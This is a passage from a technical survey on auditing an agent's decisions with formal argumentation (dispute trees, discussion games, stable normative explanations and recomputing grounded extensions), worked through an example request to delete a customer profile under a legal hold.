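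Čyras and colleagues name three guarantees that dispute trees often carry: an explanation exists, it establishes the argument's status, and all its arguments are relevant. Both trees satisfy all three under admissible semantics, because each shows only that its decision belongs to some admissible set. These guarantees do not establish that either decision is better justified than the alternative, though a reviewer may read "justified" that way.

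In *Choices and their Consequences*, Baumann and Ulbricht (2021) identify the missing information. They prove that any extension under Dung's standard semantics splits into choices made on even cycles (loops with an even number of attacks) and a computation that follows from those choices without further discretion. They argue that the choices can serve as the explanation of the extension. For this customer, the explanation would be "the agent chose A over B". This is more useful than the tree because the reviewer's next question is who allowed the agent to choose.

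A record should show whether the tree is finite and which arguments appear more than once on the same branch. If the decision is not in the grounded extension, the record should also include the result of a search for a tree supporting the opposite decision.

### Explaining a refusal

Customers have more reason to ask about a refusal than about a deletion they requested. A rejected argument has no admissible tree, so its rejection has to be explained another way. Paulino-Passos and Toni use arbitrated dispute trees, which label each argument as winning or losing and can have a losing argument at the root. A winning argument has all its attackers as children, labelled losing, while a losing argument has exactly one attacker as a child, labelled winning.

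If the hold is in force and ranks above the request, the tree for A contains only A and B, and A loses because nothing attacks B. D doesn't need to appear because E refutes it. But if the profile is a finance record, E fails and there are two correct trees, one in which A loses to B and one in which A loses to D. A record that stores only one of them has the same weakness as the rule engine that logs only "legal hold: keep". For refusals, the record should list every winning attacker.

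The labels also don't cover the standoff between A and B, in which neither argument wins or loses. Paulino-Passos and Toni avoid this problem by assuming that the graph has no cycles. Company policies may contain cycles, so the program must be able to report "undecided". To prove that an argument in a cyclic graph has no admissible tree, the program has to check every reply the proponent could make and show where each one fails.

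A refusal may also rest on something absent from the file. In *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation*, Schulz and Toni (2014) explain the results of logic programs with attack trees. Each node contains a whole argument with its rules and facts, and the tree can explain why something is in a solution or missing from it. In their example, an eye doctor wants to offer laser surgery to Peter, a short-sighted student, but the decision support system recommends an artificial lens inside the eye. The rule for laser surgery requires that the patient is not short of money. The system infers that Peter is short of money because he is a student and the file does not mention rich parents.

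The doctor can fill that gap by adding the fact that Peter's parents are rich. The program's rules then allow two solutions, one with laser surgery and one with the lens, because each treatment is available only if the other is not chosen. The correction removes the reason for a refusal but produces another pair of equally good trees.

### A short answer for the client, a tree for the reviewer

Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of explanation by their readers. A lean explanation is for people who do not need the mechanism, so it mentions only the decision's inputs, such as the goals the chosen option meets. An argumentative explanation is for people who want to know how the system selected the option, and it comes from a dispute tree.

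In one example, a financial adviser recommends bonds to a client. The lean explanation is that bonds meet the client's two goals, stability and low risk. It stays lean even if the adviser adds that bonds bring regular income, which gives stability, and good diversity, which lowers the risk. In the argumentative version, the proponent claims that bonds are a good choice, the opponent questions whether they meet each goal, and the proponent proves that they do. A company can derive the lean version from the argumentative one, so it can store the tree and send customers the short text.

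A lean explanation doesn't show which criterion produced the choice. The paper defines several. A strict one accepts only options that meet all goals, and a weaker one accepts an option that meets every goal that at least one option meets. Bonds satisfy both, so the client cannot tell which the adviser used. The difference matters for the next client, whose goals no product fully meets, because the adviser would recommend nothing under the strict criterion.

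The deletion request has the same problem. "You asked for deletion, the hold has ended and the profile contains no finance data" is a good letter to the customer, but its wording would be the same if the company had ranked legal holds and deletion requests in the wrong order.

### Shortening an explanation

In the original graph every reply is needed, since only C answers B and only E answers D. Adding one argument shows how the methods for shortening explanations differ. The new argument, G, is that the hold covers only the customer's e-mails, not the profile. G attacks B, so the agent now has two independent answers to the hold.

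**Related admissibility** keeps out true but irrelevant material. In their 2015 paper, Fan and Toni call a set of arguments related admissible if it is admissible and all its members defend one argument in it, called the topic, directly or through a chain of replies. In their example, an agent choosing accommodation in London picks a student residence over the John Howard Hotel, which is neither quiet nor cheap, and the Ritz, which is fully booked and not cheap. The agent also knows that London has good public transport, but the explanation omits this fact because it answers no objection.

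Several explanations remain. "Neither hotel is cheap" is minimal, meaning no other explanation uses fewer arguments. "The John Howard is not quiet and the Ritz is fully booked" uses more, but it is compact, meaning it would no longer be an explanation if any part were removed. The verbose explanation gives all the reasons. Someone who reads only the minimal one might reconsider the Ritz when its prices fall, even though it is fully booked.

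*Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) defines **necessary and sufficient arguments**. An argument is necessary for A if it is relevant to A and no admissible set can contain A without it. For the deletion with G added, the only necessary argument is E, so the explanation is "the profile is not a finance record". C and G are not necessary because each can replace the other. The explanation therefore omits the legal hold, even though it is the most serious objection and the agent has two good answers to it.

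A set of arguments is sufficient for A if it is relevant and conflict-free and defends A against all its attackers. {C, E}, {E, G} and {C, E, G} all qualify. Borg and Bex are not quite consistent about which attackers count. In one example, they accept a single argument as sufficient even though it cannot defend itself against an attack. That argument is not an admissible set, but their first proposition about sufficiency states that sufficient sets are always admissible. The proof makes clear that the set must also defend against indirect attackers. A company should program that stricter version. Under it, if someone objects that a trainee signed the release notice, and the general counsel's confirmation answers the objection, C needs the confirmation to be sufficient against the hold.

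Borg and Bex's definition of sufficiency can mislead when applied to refusals. It counts any direct attacker of A as sufficient for rejecting A, since the attacker would be sufficient if accepted. When the hold is in force and the profile is not a finance record, D still qualifies even though E has refuted it, so a program that printed D would give the customer a false reason. They also define a basic explanation of non-acceptance, which includes only the direct and indirect attackers that the accepted arguments do not attack. In this case, it correctly returns only B.

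An argument is necessary for a rejection if removing it would get the rejected argument accepted. With a live hold on a genuine finance record there is no such argument, because removing B leaves D and removing D leaves B. The customer can infer that getting the hold lifted will not be enough. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, extend the distinction to weighted argument graphs, which contain supports as well as attacks and give each argument a computed strength. They look for sufficient, necessary and counterfactual causes when an update to the graph changes which of two arguments is stronger. A reviewer would look for the same kinds of causes if a policy update reversed a decision.

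**Strong explanations** address the possibility that some arguments will disappear. Ulbricht and Wallner, in *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, define a strong explanation of A as a set of arguments such that A is acceptable in every part of the graph that contains the set. Their example is a debate in 2020 about holding a conference online:

- *e*: hold it online, to avoid spreading the virus.
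- *d*: an online meeting is not the same experience. This attacks *e*.
- *c*: true, but not in 2020. This attacks *d*.
- *b*: flying damages the environment. This attacks both *c* and *d*.
- *a*: our community is too small to have much effect on the climate. This attacks *b*.

The only admissible set that contains *e* is {*a*, *c*, *e*}, but {*c*, *e*} is already a strong explanation because the online meeting is accepted whether or not *a* is present. If *a* is missing, *b* defeats both *c* and *d*, so nothing is left to attack *e*. If *a* is present, it defeats *b*, and *c* defeats *d*.

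This is valuable for an audit because evidence can turn out to be unusable. A strong explanation identifies the arguments that the decision needs, or at least one set that is enough to protect it. But the guarantee covers only removals from the recorded graph, not new arguments such as a second legal hold that the agent never found. The smallest strong explanations can also contain arguments that attack each other, which would look odd in a justification. This happens because one argument is needed if a certain objection is present and another if it is absent. Checking whether a set is a strong explanation can take a lot of computation, even under grounded semantics. The whole grounded extension is an easily computed fallback, since it is always a strong explanation of each of its members.

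In a company, documents disappear more often than arguments, and several arguments may depend on the same document. Ulbricht and Wallner's *Strongly Accepting Subframeworks* connects the approach with structured argumentation.

For the deletion request with G added, the methods give these results:

| Method | Explanation of A | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal or compact related admissible set | {A, C, E} or {A, E, G} | The other answer to the hold |
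| Verbose related admissible set | {A, C, E, G} | That one answer to the hold would have been enough |
| Smallest sufficient set | {C, E} or {E, G} | The other answer to the hold |
| Necessary arguments | {E} | Both answers to the hold |
| Smallest strong explanation | {A, C, E} or {A, E, G} | The other answer to the hold |

None of these sets contains B or D, the two objections to deleting the profile. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their conclusion in their own files, and by that standard none of the sets could serve as the record. They can shorten what a reviewer sees first, as long as the full graph stays on file. A dispute tree includes the objections, but its size is a problem.

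### How a small graph becomes a large tree

A graph contains each argument once. A tree repeats an argument on every branch where it occurs, and the repetitions multiply.

Suppose each proponent argument has two attackers, and the same next argument answers both. This is quite natural in policy work, where one clause of a charter may answer both an objection about who signed a notice and an objection about when it was signed. After ten rounds, the graph contains 11 proponent arguments and 20 attackers, 31 in all. In the tree, the second proponent argument appears twice, the third four times, and the last 1,024 times, once at each leaf. The tree has 4,093 nodes in total.

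A program can avoid most of this by printing each repeated branch once and referring back to it. The result is no longer a tree, and the reviewer has to follow cross-references, but 31 arguments are easier to read than 4,093 nodes.

The number of different trees can grow just as fast. If a decision faces ten objections, and each has two replies of its own that nothing attacks, the graph again has 31 arguments. Each tree has only 21 nodes, but the proponent can choose either reply to each objection, which makes 1,024 different trees, all of them correct. Storing them all would be pointless. Paulino-Passos and Toni consider storing every tree for their own system and conclude that a full collection could be less informative than the graph, because the trees overlap and the graph repeats nothing. They prefer to show a single tree. That is reasonable if all the trees support the same decision,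 as they do in graphs without cycles, but dangerous if different trees support different decisions.

### Reusing a tree for another case

An agent that handles thousands of similar requests produces thousands of similar trees. Reviewers would save work if they could rely on a tree they had already approved when reviewing the next one. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that this is possible under certain conditions for a system that decides new cases by comparing them with old ones.

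Their example is a loan system that uses each applicant's age and income. The default case is a 30-year-old who earns £25,000, and the default outcome is refusal. Past cases are the arguments, and an unusual past case can attack a more ordinary one that had the opposite outcome. A past case is relevant to a new applicant only if its age and income both lie between the default values and the applicant's, inclusive. The new applicant's case attacks all irrelevant cases, and the system refuses the loan if the default case is in the grounded extension.

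For an applicant aged 90 who earns £200,000, the system grants the loan, and the arbitrated dispute tree has one branch:

1. The default refusal loses.
2. It loses to a past approval, at age 40 and £30,000.
3. A past refusal, at age 60 and £42,000, attacks that approval but loses.
4. It loses to another approval, at age 86 and £150,000.

Now a 50-year-old who earns £50,000 applies. The cases at 60 and 86 are irrelevant to this applicant, so the deepest relevant case on the branch is the approval at 40, a winner. According to the theorem, the new applicant gets the same outcome as the old one if the deepest relevant case on every branch is a winner. One can also construct the new tree directly by keeping the branch down to the refusal at 60, which attacks the approval at 40, and putting the new applicant below that refusal as the reason it fails.

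A tree that passes this test for a new case is guaranteed to imply the same outcome the system would give if run from scratch. Two approved trees can therefore never imply opposite outcomes for the same applicant, and later explanations never require withdrawing a conclusion drawn from an earlier one.

Other explanations lack this property. Suppose a system approves the 50-year-old and explains that it would have refused someone aged 75 with £43,000. A reader may infer that smaller changes would not alter the decision, and so expect the system to approve someone aged 65 with £45,000. Paulino-Passos and Toni describe a case in which the system refuses that applicant too.

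The theorem guarantees "faithfulness" only in the sense of agreement with the system's output for other inputs. It does not establish whether an agent acted on that output.

The test often gives no answer, because the tree implies nothing about the new applicant if the deepest relevant case on any branch is a losing case. For someone aged 19 who earns £110,000, the only relevant case in the tree is the default refusal. The system still grants the loan, because a past applicant aged 20 who earned £100,000 was approved, and that case isn't in the tree. For someone aged 21 with the same £110,000 income, that approval isn't relevant and the system refuses the loan. A reviewer with only the tree could not tell the two applicants apart. Paulino-Passos and Toni leave open how often reusing a tree would work in practice, and whether it would save any time.

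A company could not apply the theorem directly to its deletion agent, because the proof depends on a fixed collection of past cases, in which the tree already shows every past case that attacks a winning argument. A new deletion request brings new facts, and each may support an attack that no earlier tree contains. If the customer has two legal holds and the legal department has released only one, the old tree's answer to "a legal hold covers this customer" is wrong.

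## Answering a reviewer's questions through dialogue

A reviewer who suspects a second legal hold wants to raise it right away, see the answer and challenge that answer, rather than start with the finance branch of a dispute tree. A finished tree already contains the objections and replies for such an exchange. In a dialogue, the reviewer plays the opponent and chooses the next objection, and the software finds a reply in the graph.

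*Winning by Numbers* describes this step for the grounded extension. To show that an argument belongs to the extension, it is enough to find a strongly admissible set that contains it. This is an admissible set whose chains of defence all end in unattacked arguments. A program can display the set or use it to run a discussion. For the deletion request, {A, C, E} is such a set.

### A discussion game for the grounded extension

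Caminada (2015), in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, defines a game with four moves. The proponent, here the software, has only the first:

- **HTB(X)**, "X has to be the case", claims that everyone must accept X.
- **CB(X)**, "X can be the case", raises X as an objection that nobody has ruled out.
- **CONCEDE(X)** accepts X, once the opponent has retracted every objection to it.
- **RETRACT(X)** gives up objection X, once the opponent has conceded an argument that attacks it.

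The game starts with an HTB move for the decision. Each later HTB must attack the objection just raised, and each CB must attack the latest HTB claim that the opponent has not conceded. The opponent must make any available concession or retraction before the game can continue. The proponent wins when the opponent concedes the first argument. If an argument appears in two HTB or CB moves, the game ends and the proponent loses, because the proponent has either argued in a circle or relied on an argument that also served as an objection.

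The deletion request takes ten moves:

| Move | Player | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. HTB(A) | Software | The game opens with the decision to delete |
| 2. CB(B) | Reviewer | The legal hold attacks A |
| 3. HTB(C) | Software | The release attacks B |
| 4. CONCEDE(C) | Reviewer | Nothing attacks C |
| 5. RETRACT(B) | Reviewer | The reviewer has conceded C, which attacks B |
| 6. CB(D) | Reviewer | The finance rule attacks A, which is still open |
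| 7. HTB(E) | Software | The data fields refute D |
| 8. CONCEDE(E) | Reviewer | Nothing attacks E |
| 9. RETRACT(D) | Reviewer | The reviewer has conceded E, which attacks D |
| 10. CONCEDE(A) | Reviewer | The reviewer has retracted both objections to A |

A reviewer who started with the finance rule would reach the same result. Caminada proves that the proponent can always win for an argument in the grounded extension, whatever order the opponent chooses. As proponent, the software numbers the arguments by their distance from unattacked ones (1 for C and E, 2 for B and D, 3 for A) and always replies with the lowest-numbered argument available. An earlier game by Caminada and Podlaszewski lacked this guarantee. In one example, the proponent loses a sound case because the opponent asks about one objection before another. An audit tool with that flaw could give two reviewers different verdicts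 on the same file.

If the software wins one completed dialogue, that proves the decision is in the grounded extension, because the reviewer cannot concede A without first raising and retracting every attack on it in the graph. Losing a dialogue does not prove that the decision is outside the extension, since the software may have chosen a poor reply, such as the May e-mail in the earlier example.

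The game is also much shorter than some trees, because a concession holds for the rest of the discussion. With the lowest-number strategy, the number of moves is twice the number of arguments used. The graph of 31 arguments that produced a tree of 4,093 nodes takes 62 moves.

The word "concede" could mislead later readers of the transcript. The reviewer has no other legal move at move 4, because the graph contains no attack on C. A reviewer who believes the release notice is a forgery has to concede it or abandon the game, unless the software lets them add an argument and recomputes the outcome. The transcript therefore doesn't show that anyone examined the notice. Caminada planned to study whether playing the game increases people's trust in this kind of reasoning, but for an audit it would be more useful to know whether playing it lowers their trust when the graph is wrong.

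Winning a discussion proves less under preferred semantics. Shams, De Vos and colleagues, in *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, use such a discussion to explain why an agent skipped a goal or broke a norm. In their example, an agent wants to go on strike, submit a report and earn a certificate. It cannot both strike and submit the report, and two plans tie for best. If someone asks why the first plan omits the report, the answer is that this plan includes the strike. The same method would justify the second plan equally well, just as the two dispute trees supported opposite decisions.

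The first plan also breaks a rule about attending a meeting. The sample answer is that the plan obeys a conflicting rule about an interview. It leaves out the fact that the agent ranks the interview rule higher, although a reviewer would want to check that ranking first.

### All the trees for and against a conclusion

A reviewer who has to choose which objections to raise may not think of the right one. *Formalizing dialectical explanation support for argument-based reasoning in knowledge-based systems* (García, Chesñevar and colleagues, 2013) formally defines explanations for systems that weigh arguments and counterarguments. *Defeasible logic programming* describes the resulting method for DeLP, a programming language with facts, strict rules and defeasible rules. The method's explanations present all the arguments for and against a conclusion at once.

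Each tree starts from one argument for or against the conclusion. Below every argument come all the arguments that defeat it, whereas a dispute tree gives the proponent only one reply to each objection. The program marks the tree from the bottom up. An argument is undefeated if it has nothing below it or if everything directly below it is defeated. Otherwise it is defeated. The explanation then consists of three sets of marked trees:

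- trees that establish the conclusion
- trees that establish its opposite
- trees for either side whose starting argument is defeated

In the paper's example, Bob likes opera and there is a show tonight. It is also his birthday, when friends usually visit and he stays at home. Friends and a show together would be a reason to go, but one friend is bringing her baby. That makes two arguments for going and two against, so there are four trees. Both trees for staying at home succeed, and both for going fail.

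For the deletion request, the explanation would contain one successful tree for deleting, starting from A, and two failed trees for keeping, starting from B and D. If the hold were live and the profile were a finance record, both trees for keeping would succeed. The explanation would then contain both reasons for the refusal, whereas a single tree might include only one.

DeLP also handles the conflict between an unranked A and B better than admissible dispute trees do. It forbids repeating an argument along a branch, so A cannot be reused to counter B. The trees for deleting and keeping both fail, and the program answers "undecided". It answers "unknown" when a question uses a term missing from the program. A reviewer who asks about a "litigation freeze" will learn that the rules contain no such term, rather than that no freeze exists.

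Even the full set of trees can omit an objection, because DeLP builds no argument that contradicts its facts and strict rules. If "not a finance record" follows strictly from the data fields, the program never constructs D, so the explanation contains no finance objection. To show the dispute, someone has to code the profile's classification as a defeasible rule.

DeLP servers create another difficulty for auditors. A client can send private facts with a question, and the server discards them after answering. The client also chooses the operator that combines these facts with the server's own. One operator gives priority to the client's facts and another to the server's. Suppose the server stores the fact that the hold is open, and the deletion agent sends the fact that it is not. The first operator leads to deletion and the second to keeping the profile. Either way, the program drops one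 fact before it builds any arguments, so no tree shows the contradiction. The record therefore needs the private facts and the operator as well as the trees.

### "Why delete, despite the legal hold?"

A reviewer with a particular worry wants a specific answer rather than every tree or a general justification. For example, they may want to know why the company had to delete the profile when another rule seemed to require keeping it. *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2024) presents dialogues for answering questions of the form "why this obligation, despite that one?"

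They use input/output logic, in which facts trigger norms and norms produce obligations. Constraints then exclude obligations that cannot all hold together or that contradict a fixed circumstance. In some arguments, facts and norms are the reasons for an obligation. Other arguments show that certain norms cannot apply in the situation.

The explainer opens by stating an obligation, and the questioner asks why it holds despite another. The explainer gives an argument and challenges the questioner to support the other obligation. From then on, both sides mainly attack each other's arguments. An answer succeeds if it meets four conditions:

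1. The explainer has an argument for the obligation and can meet every direct and indirect objection to it.
2. There is an argument for the other obligation, and the two arguments cannot stand together.
3. The explainer can defeat the other argument and meet every objection to that defeat.
4. The explainer's answers under conditions 1 and 3 are compatible.

The example is a well-known puzzle about Billie, who ought to go and help her neighbors. If she goes, she must tell them she is coming, and if she doesn't go, she must not tell them. She doesn't go. The questioner asks why she must not tell them, despite the apparent duty to do so. The explainer replies that she isn't going. The questioner objects that she ought to go and therefore ought to tell them, which conflicts with the explainer's conclusion. The explainer answers that the duty to go cannot guide her now, because she is not going.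 This answer removes the reason for telling them and is consistent with the explainer's first argument.

The same conditions apply to the deletion request:

| Condition | What meets it | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Support for deletion | A, with C answering the hold and E answering the finance rule | The profile contains invoices, so E is false |
| 2. A real conflict | B requires keeping the profile, and the company cannot both keep and delete it | The hold covers only e-mails, so the company can obey both rules |
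| 3. An answer to the hold | C defeats B, and nothing attacks C | A trainee signed the release and nobody with authority confirmed it |
| 4. Compatible answers | C and E can both be true | The agent answers D with "this is not a finance record" and B with "the hold exempts finance records" |

The fourth condition catches an error that a reviewer reading one branch at a time could miss. Each reply in the last cell would be a good answer alone, but together they require the profile both to be a finance record and not to be one.

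This application uses the conditions but not the whole logic. Van Berkel and Straßer's norms produce obligations, and none can disable another norm the way the release rule d₃ does. Their formal system would need an extension to run this dialogue.

A dialogue is **successful** if it meets all four conditions. It is **semi-successful** if the explainer supports the obligation but the questioner doesn't show that it conflicts with the other obligation. The question "Why delete, despite the duty to notify the customer?" would lead to a semi-successful dialogue, since the company can do both. All other dialogues are **unsuccessful**, for example because the explainer cannot answer the hold.

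A semi-successful result may also mean that the questioner overlooked a real conflict. Under the protocol, the questioner must show that the two obligations clash and that the explainer's answers contradict each other. An audit tool should search for both problems on the reviewer's behalf. Van Berkel and Straßer's guarantees apply only to saturated dialogues, in which the players have made every move the graph and the rules allow. A reviewer who asks only a few questions will seldom saturate the dialogue.

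#### What a successful dialogue proves

When norms conflict, one can usually choose among several sets of them to obey, each as large as consistency permits. Earlier work matched these sets with stable extensions, which are conflict-free sets of arguments that attack every argument outside them. A stable extension accepts or rejects every argument in the graph, so it is awkward to use in a dialogue about only a few of them.

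Van Berkel and Straßer prove that in their logic the stable and preferred extensions coincide, and that the grounded extension contains exactly the arguments common to all stable extensions. A saturated dialogue under preferred rules therefore shows that the obligation follows from at least one selection of norms, while one under grounded rules shows that the same argument for it survives in every selection.

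The grounded extension is also provably complete after two rounds. Every objection to an argument in it has an immediate answer that is based only on facts and constraints and can't be attacked. A reviewer could then check each answer without following a long chain of replies.

These results don't cover rankings between norms, which matter most when a hold is still in force. Without a ranking, the questions "why delete, despite the hold?" and "why keep, despite the request?" both have successful answers under preferred rules, but neither does under grounded rules. The dialogue also cannot include the company's actual reason for keeping the profile, which is that holds rank above requests.

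Rankings are part of one of the five challenges that van Berkel and Straßer leave open:

- **Types of conflict.** "No parking, except for medical staff" contains an exception. "Don't be late, but if you are, by no more than ten minutes" contains a fallback for people who have already broken the rule. A good explanation would make clear which kind of conflict is involved.
- **The questioner's understanding.** The explainer should find out what the questioner doesn't know and keep track of what each side has accepted. A new employee and the general counsel need different answers about the same hold.
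- **Mistaken contrasts.** If the two obligations are compatible, the explainer should show this, and the questioner should be able to withdraw or replace the question.
- **Priorities and permissions.** Policies rank norms and grant permissions as well as imposing duties. Permissions behave differently in a dispute, because defeating a prohibition with a permission doesn't generally bring back a duty.
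- **Reasoning from cases.** Lawyers and ethicists often argue from precedents and balance reasons against one another, which requires a different kind of explanation.

Conflicts among more than two rules are also hard to explain. A company might require deletion within 30 days, committee approval of every deletion, and quarterly committee meetings. Any two of these rules are compatible, but all three together can make a timely deletion impossible. An arrow between two of them would wrongly show that those two conflict. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) criticizes existing explanations for handling such conflicts poorly, and proposes dialogues that both compute and explain answers from inconsistent information.

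### Will a later fact overturn the decision?

The reviewer may still be worried about something that isn't in the graph yet, and the decisive fact can be hard to find. In Australia, for example, federal rules let people withhold information about certain old convictions, but an exclusion applies when a prescribed body collects information under another law about people who work with children. Someone who read only the main rules would miss this exclusion.

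Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, give a test for this. They start from a set of facts F, a set of rules R and a ranking of the rules. F is a stable explanation of a conclusion if two conditions hold:

1. The conclusion follows from F, R and the ranking.
2. It still follows from every larger consistent set of facts F′ that contains F, with the same rules and ranking.

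Only basic facts, meaning facts that no rule in R derives, may enter F or F′. They can include obligations and permissions from outside the rule set. A weaker version, deontic stability, requires only that the conclusion survive the addition of such obligations and permissions.

Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023) restate the idea for argument graphs in a follow-up also titled *Stable Normative Explanations*. Their definition is slightly stricter, because the same minimal set of arguments must continue to explain the conclusion. In their example, a license permits people to engage in credit activities, but insolvency triggers a ban that overrides it. "She has a license" is not a stable explanation of why she may lend, because she could turn out to be insolvent, but "she is insolvent" is a stable explanation of why she may not, because no other fact in the rules can lift the ban.

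The 2022 paper uses a similar example and classifies the license as stable. But its published ranking doesn't place the license rule above the ban, so an insolvency would apparently block the permission there too. Adding that one priority would make the classification correct. A company that stores a certificate of stability should let reviewers recompute it like any other result.

For the deletion request, neither likely outcome is stable. A second hold notice would overturn a decision to delete, and a release notice would overturn a refusal that rests on a live hold. A refusal would be stable if it rested on the established fact that the profile is a finance record, because the rules as coded contain no exception to the retention duty.

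"Unstable" is therefore a weak warning, since it will apply to most ordinary deletions. The facts that would reverse the decision are more useful. If the software reports "a second hold notice", the reviewer can check whether the agent searched every register where one might appear. The reviewer should also ask when the fact arose, because the formal definition treats both later facts and missed ones as additional facts. A hold issued on 6 October doesn't make a deletion on 5 October improper, but a hold issued on 4 October that the agent missed may.

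Finding such facts can take a lot of computation. In this logic, a program can compute the outcome for a given set of facts in polynomial time, so the work stays manageable as the number of rules grows. Deciding whether an explanation is stable, however, is co-NP-complete. One set of additional facts is enough to prove instability and is easy to check, but no known method avoids a potentially enormous search in the worst case. With 20 undetermined facts, each true, false or absent, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Governatori and colleagues conclude that automated questioning to establish a legal status is not feasible in general without heuristics, which are shortcuts that work in many cases but not all. Di Florio and colleagues obtain the same complexity result for argument graphs.

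A company could limit the search to one or two additional facts, which would find the second hold quickly. It should then record the result as "no single additional fact overturns this decision", not "stable". Even a complete search covers only facts that appear in the rules, so if no rule refers to court orders, the search won't include them. It also doesn't cover new policy versions or changed priorities.

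### What to store besides the transcript

Dialogue lets a reviewer skip branches they don't doubt and follow one doubt as far as the graph allows, but it leaves an uneven record. Suppose one reviewer asks about the hold and stops after move 5 of the game, while a colleague asks only about the finance rule. Their transcripts share no objections, although both concern the same decision and graph. An outsider who found only the first transcript might conclude that nobody had considered the finance rule, or that it never applied.

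A transcript should therefore be an addition to the decision record, not a replacement for it. The graph, the sources, the priorities and the semantics have to be on file before the first question. Each dialogue then needs some information of its own:

| Store with each dialogue | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's original wording and the argument the software matched it to | A question about hold LH-0471 may receive the answer for LH-0417 |
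| Private facts sent with the question and the way the software combined them with stored facts | Nobody can reproduce the answer |
| The rules of the game and the strategy for choosing replies | A loss through a poor reply looks like a flaw in the decision |
| Whether the dialogue reached its end, and why it stopped | An abandoned discussion looks like a completed check |
| Objections the reviewer raised that the graph did not contain | The most valuable questions disappear because the software had no move for them |
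| The reviewer's own judgment, separate from forced concessions | CONCEDE(C) looks like approval of the release notice |
| The version of the graph before and after any addition | A later reader cannot tell what the agent knew when it acted |

If a reviewer adds an argument during the dialogue, the software should create a new version of the graph and leave the original unchanged. Otherwise the reviewer's argument could fill a gap in the agent's reasoning, and the archived graph would look complete even though the original was not.

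The software can also compare all the transcripts for a decision with its graph and list the attacks nobody has raised. After the two partial reviews of the deletion, that list would be empty, because one reviewer raised B and the other raised D. If both had raised B, D would still be on the list, and the next reviewer could start there.

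## Recomputing the outcome and looking for missing arguments

A reviewer can also check a decision by recomputing the outcome from the record, without querying the software. This is the most dependable check available, but it cannot detect anything missing from the record.

### Recomputing the deletion decision

Under grounded semantics the procedure has seven steps:

1. Confirm that the record is complete as a document. It should list five arguments (A to E), four attacks and the semantics, and every attack must join two listed arguments.
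2. Confirm the direction of each attack from the recorded rules and priorities. B and D attack A without being attacked in return because the hold rule and the retention rule both rank above the deletion rule. C's undercut of B needs no priority. E's attack on D succeeds unless the record ranks D's premise above E.
3. Accept every argument that nothing attacks, and give it the number 1. These are C and E.
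4. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks. These are B and D, which get the number 2.
5. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected. This is A, which gets the number 3.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until nothing changes. Any argument left over is undecided. Here there are none.
7. Compare the result with the recorded status of every argument, and then with the action. A is accepted, so the agent should have deleted the profile.

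If the statuses match but the action doesn't, the fault is in the code that turns an outcome into an action. If the statuses differ, either the graph or the recorded outcome is wrong, as in the copyright example.

If the company uses a script for these steps, it should write the script independently of the agent's own reasoner, because two programs with the same bug will give the same wrong answer.

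### What the numbers prove

An accepted argument must have only rejected attackers, and a rejected argument must have at least one accepted attacker. A circular defence can satisfy this rule. Suppose the hold register still lists the hold as open (X), so that X and C attack each other. A record could then mark A, C and E as accepted and B, D and X as rejected without breaking the rule, even though C's only defence against X is C itself.

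The numbers rule this out. They come from work by Caminada and Dunne, whose definition Caminada and Harikrishnan (2022), in *Strong Admissibility, a Tractable Algorithmic Approach (proofs)*, restate:

- An accepted argument's number is one more than the highest number among its attackers, or 1 if it has no attackers.
- A rejected argument's number is one more than the lowest number among its accepted attackers.

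The highest number counts for an accepted argument because every attack on it must be answered, while the lowest counts for a rejected argument because one successful attack is enough to reject it.

In the circular record, C's number would have to be one more than X's, and X's one more than C's. No finite numbers can satisfy this, so both are infinite. B's number is then infinite because C is its only accepted attacker, and A's is infinite because B's is. In the original graph all the numbers are finite, which proves that {A, C, E} is strongly admissible, the property the discussion game relies on, and therefore that A belongs to the grounded extension. The circularity that produces infinite numbers also makes some dispute trees endless.

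If the record contains the numbers, a reviewer can check the arguments in any order, comparing each argument's number with those of its attackers, instead of repeating the rounds. This is useful for very large graphs. Dvořák and Woltran (2014), in *On the Intertranslatability of Argumentation Semantics*, prove that verifying a grounded extension is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to be hard to split among many processors. Checking stored numbers is easy to split, because each comparison involves only one argument and its attackers.

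The proof can also omit arguments that have no bearing on the decision. Caminada and Harikrishnan build the numbering up from the unattacked arguments, stop when they reach the argument in question, and remove any others it doesn't need. Finding the smallest proof is computationally hard, and so is guaranteeing one within any fixed multiple of the smallest size. But their method is fast, and in their benchmark tests it produced proofs only slightly larger than the minimum, which is good enough for an audit because a few extra arguments do no harm.

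Leaving an attacker of an accepted argument out of a shortened proof would do harm, so a reviewer who checks the proof must take the list of attackers from the full graph rather than from the proof.

### The semantics decides what a reviewer can check

Other semantics make some of these checks much harder. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (2018) collects the known results for finite graphs, which include the following:

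| Question about the record | Worst-case difficulty | What it means for a person or a script |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set admissible? | Polynomial | Check that no member attacks another, then find a reply to each attack on the set |
| Is this the grounded extension? | Polynomial | Repeat steps 3 to 6 above |
| Is this set stable? | Polynomial | Check that no member attacks another and that the set attacks every argument outside it |
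| Is this set preferred? | coNP-complete | One larger admissible set disproves it, but confirming it may take an enormous search |
| Does A belong to every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Even a counterexample may be hard to check, because someone has to show that it really is a preferred extension |

The class in the last row is harder than the one above it, on the usual assumptions of complexity theory. *Admissibility in Strength-based Argumentation* (2022) reports the same difficulty for both preferred-semantics questions in a variant that gives arguments strengths. (Weighted argument graphs need a different recomputation, based on their scoring formula.)

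These results describe the worst case. With five arguments, a script can try all 32 sets. But the results matter for the choice of semantics, because they limit what an auditor can confirm as the graphs grow.

An admissible set is a short proof that a decision is defensible, but nobody knows a comparably short proof, for graphs in general, that it is the only defensible one. In the dispute between C and X, {A, C, E} proves that deleting is defensible, and {B, X} proves that keeping is too. A script can search for an admissible set that contains an attacker of the decision. If it finds one, some preferred extension rejects the decision.

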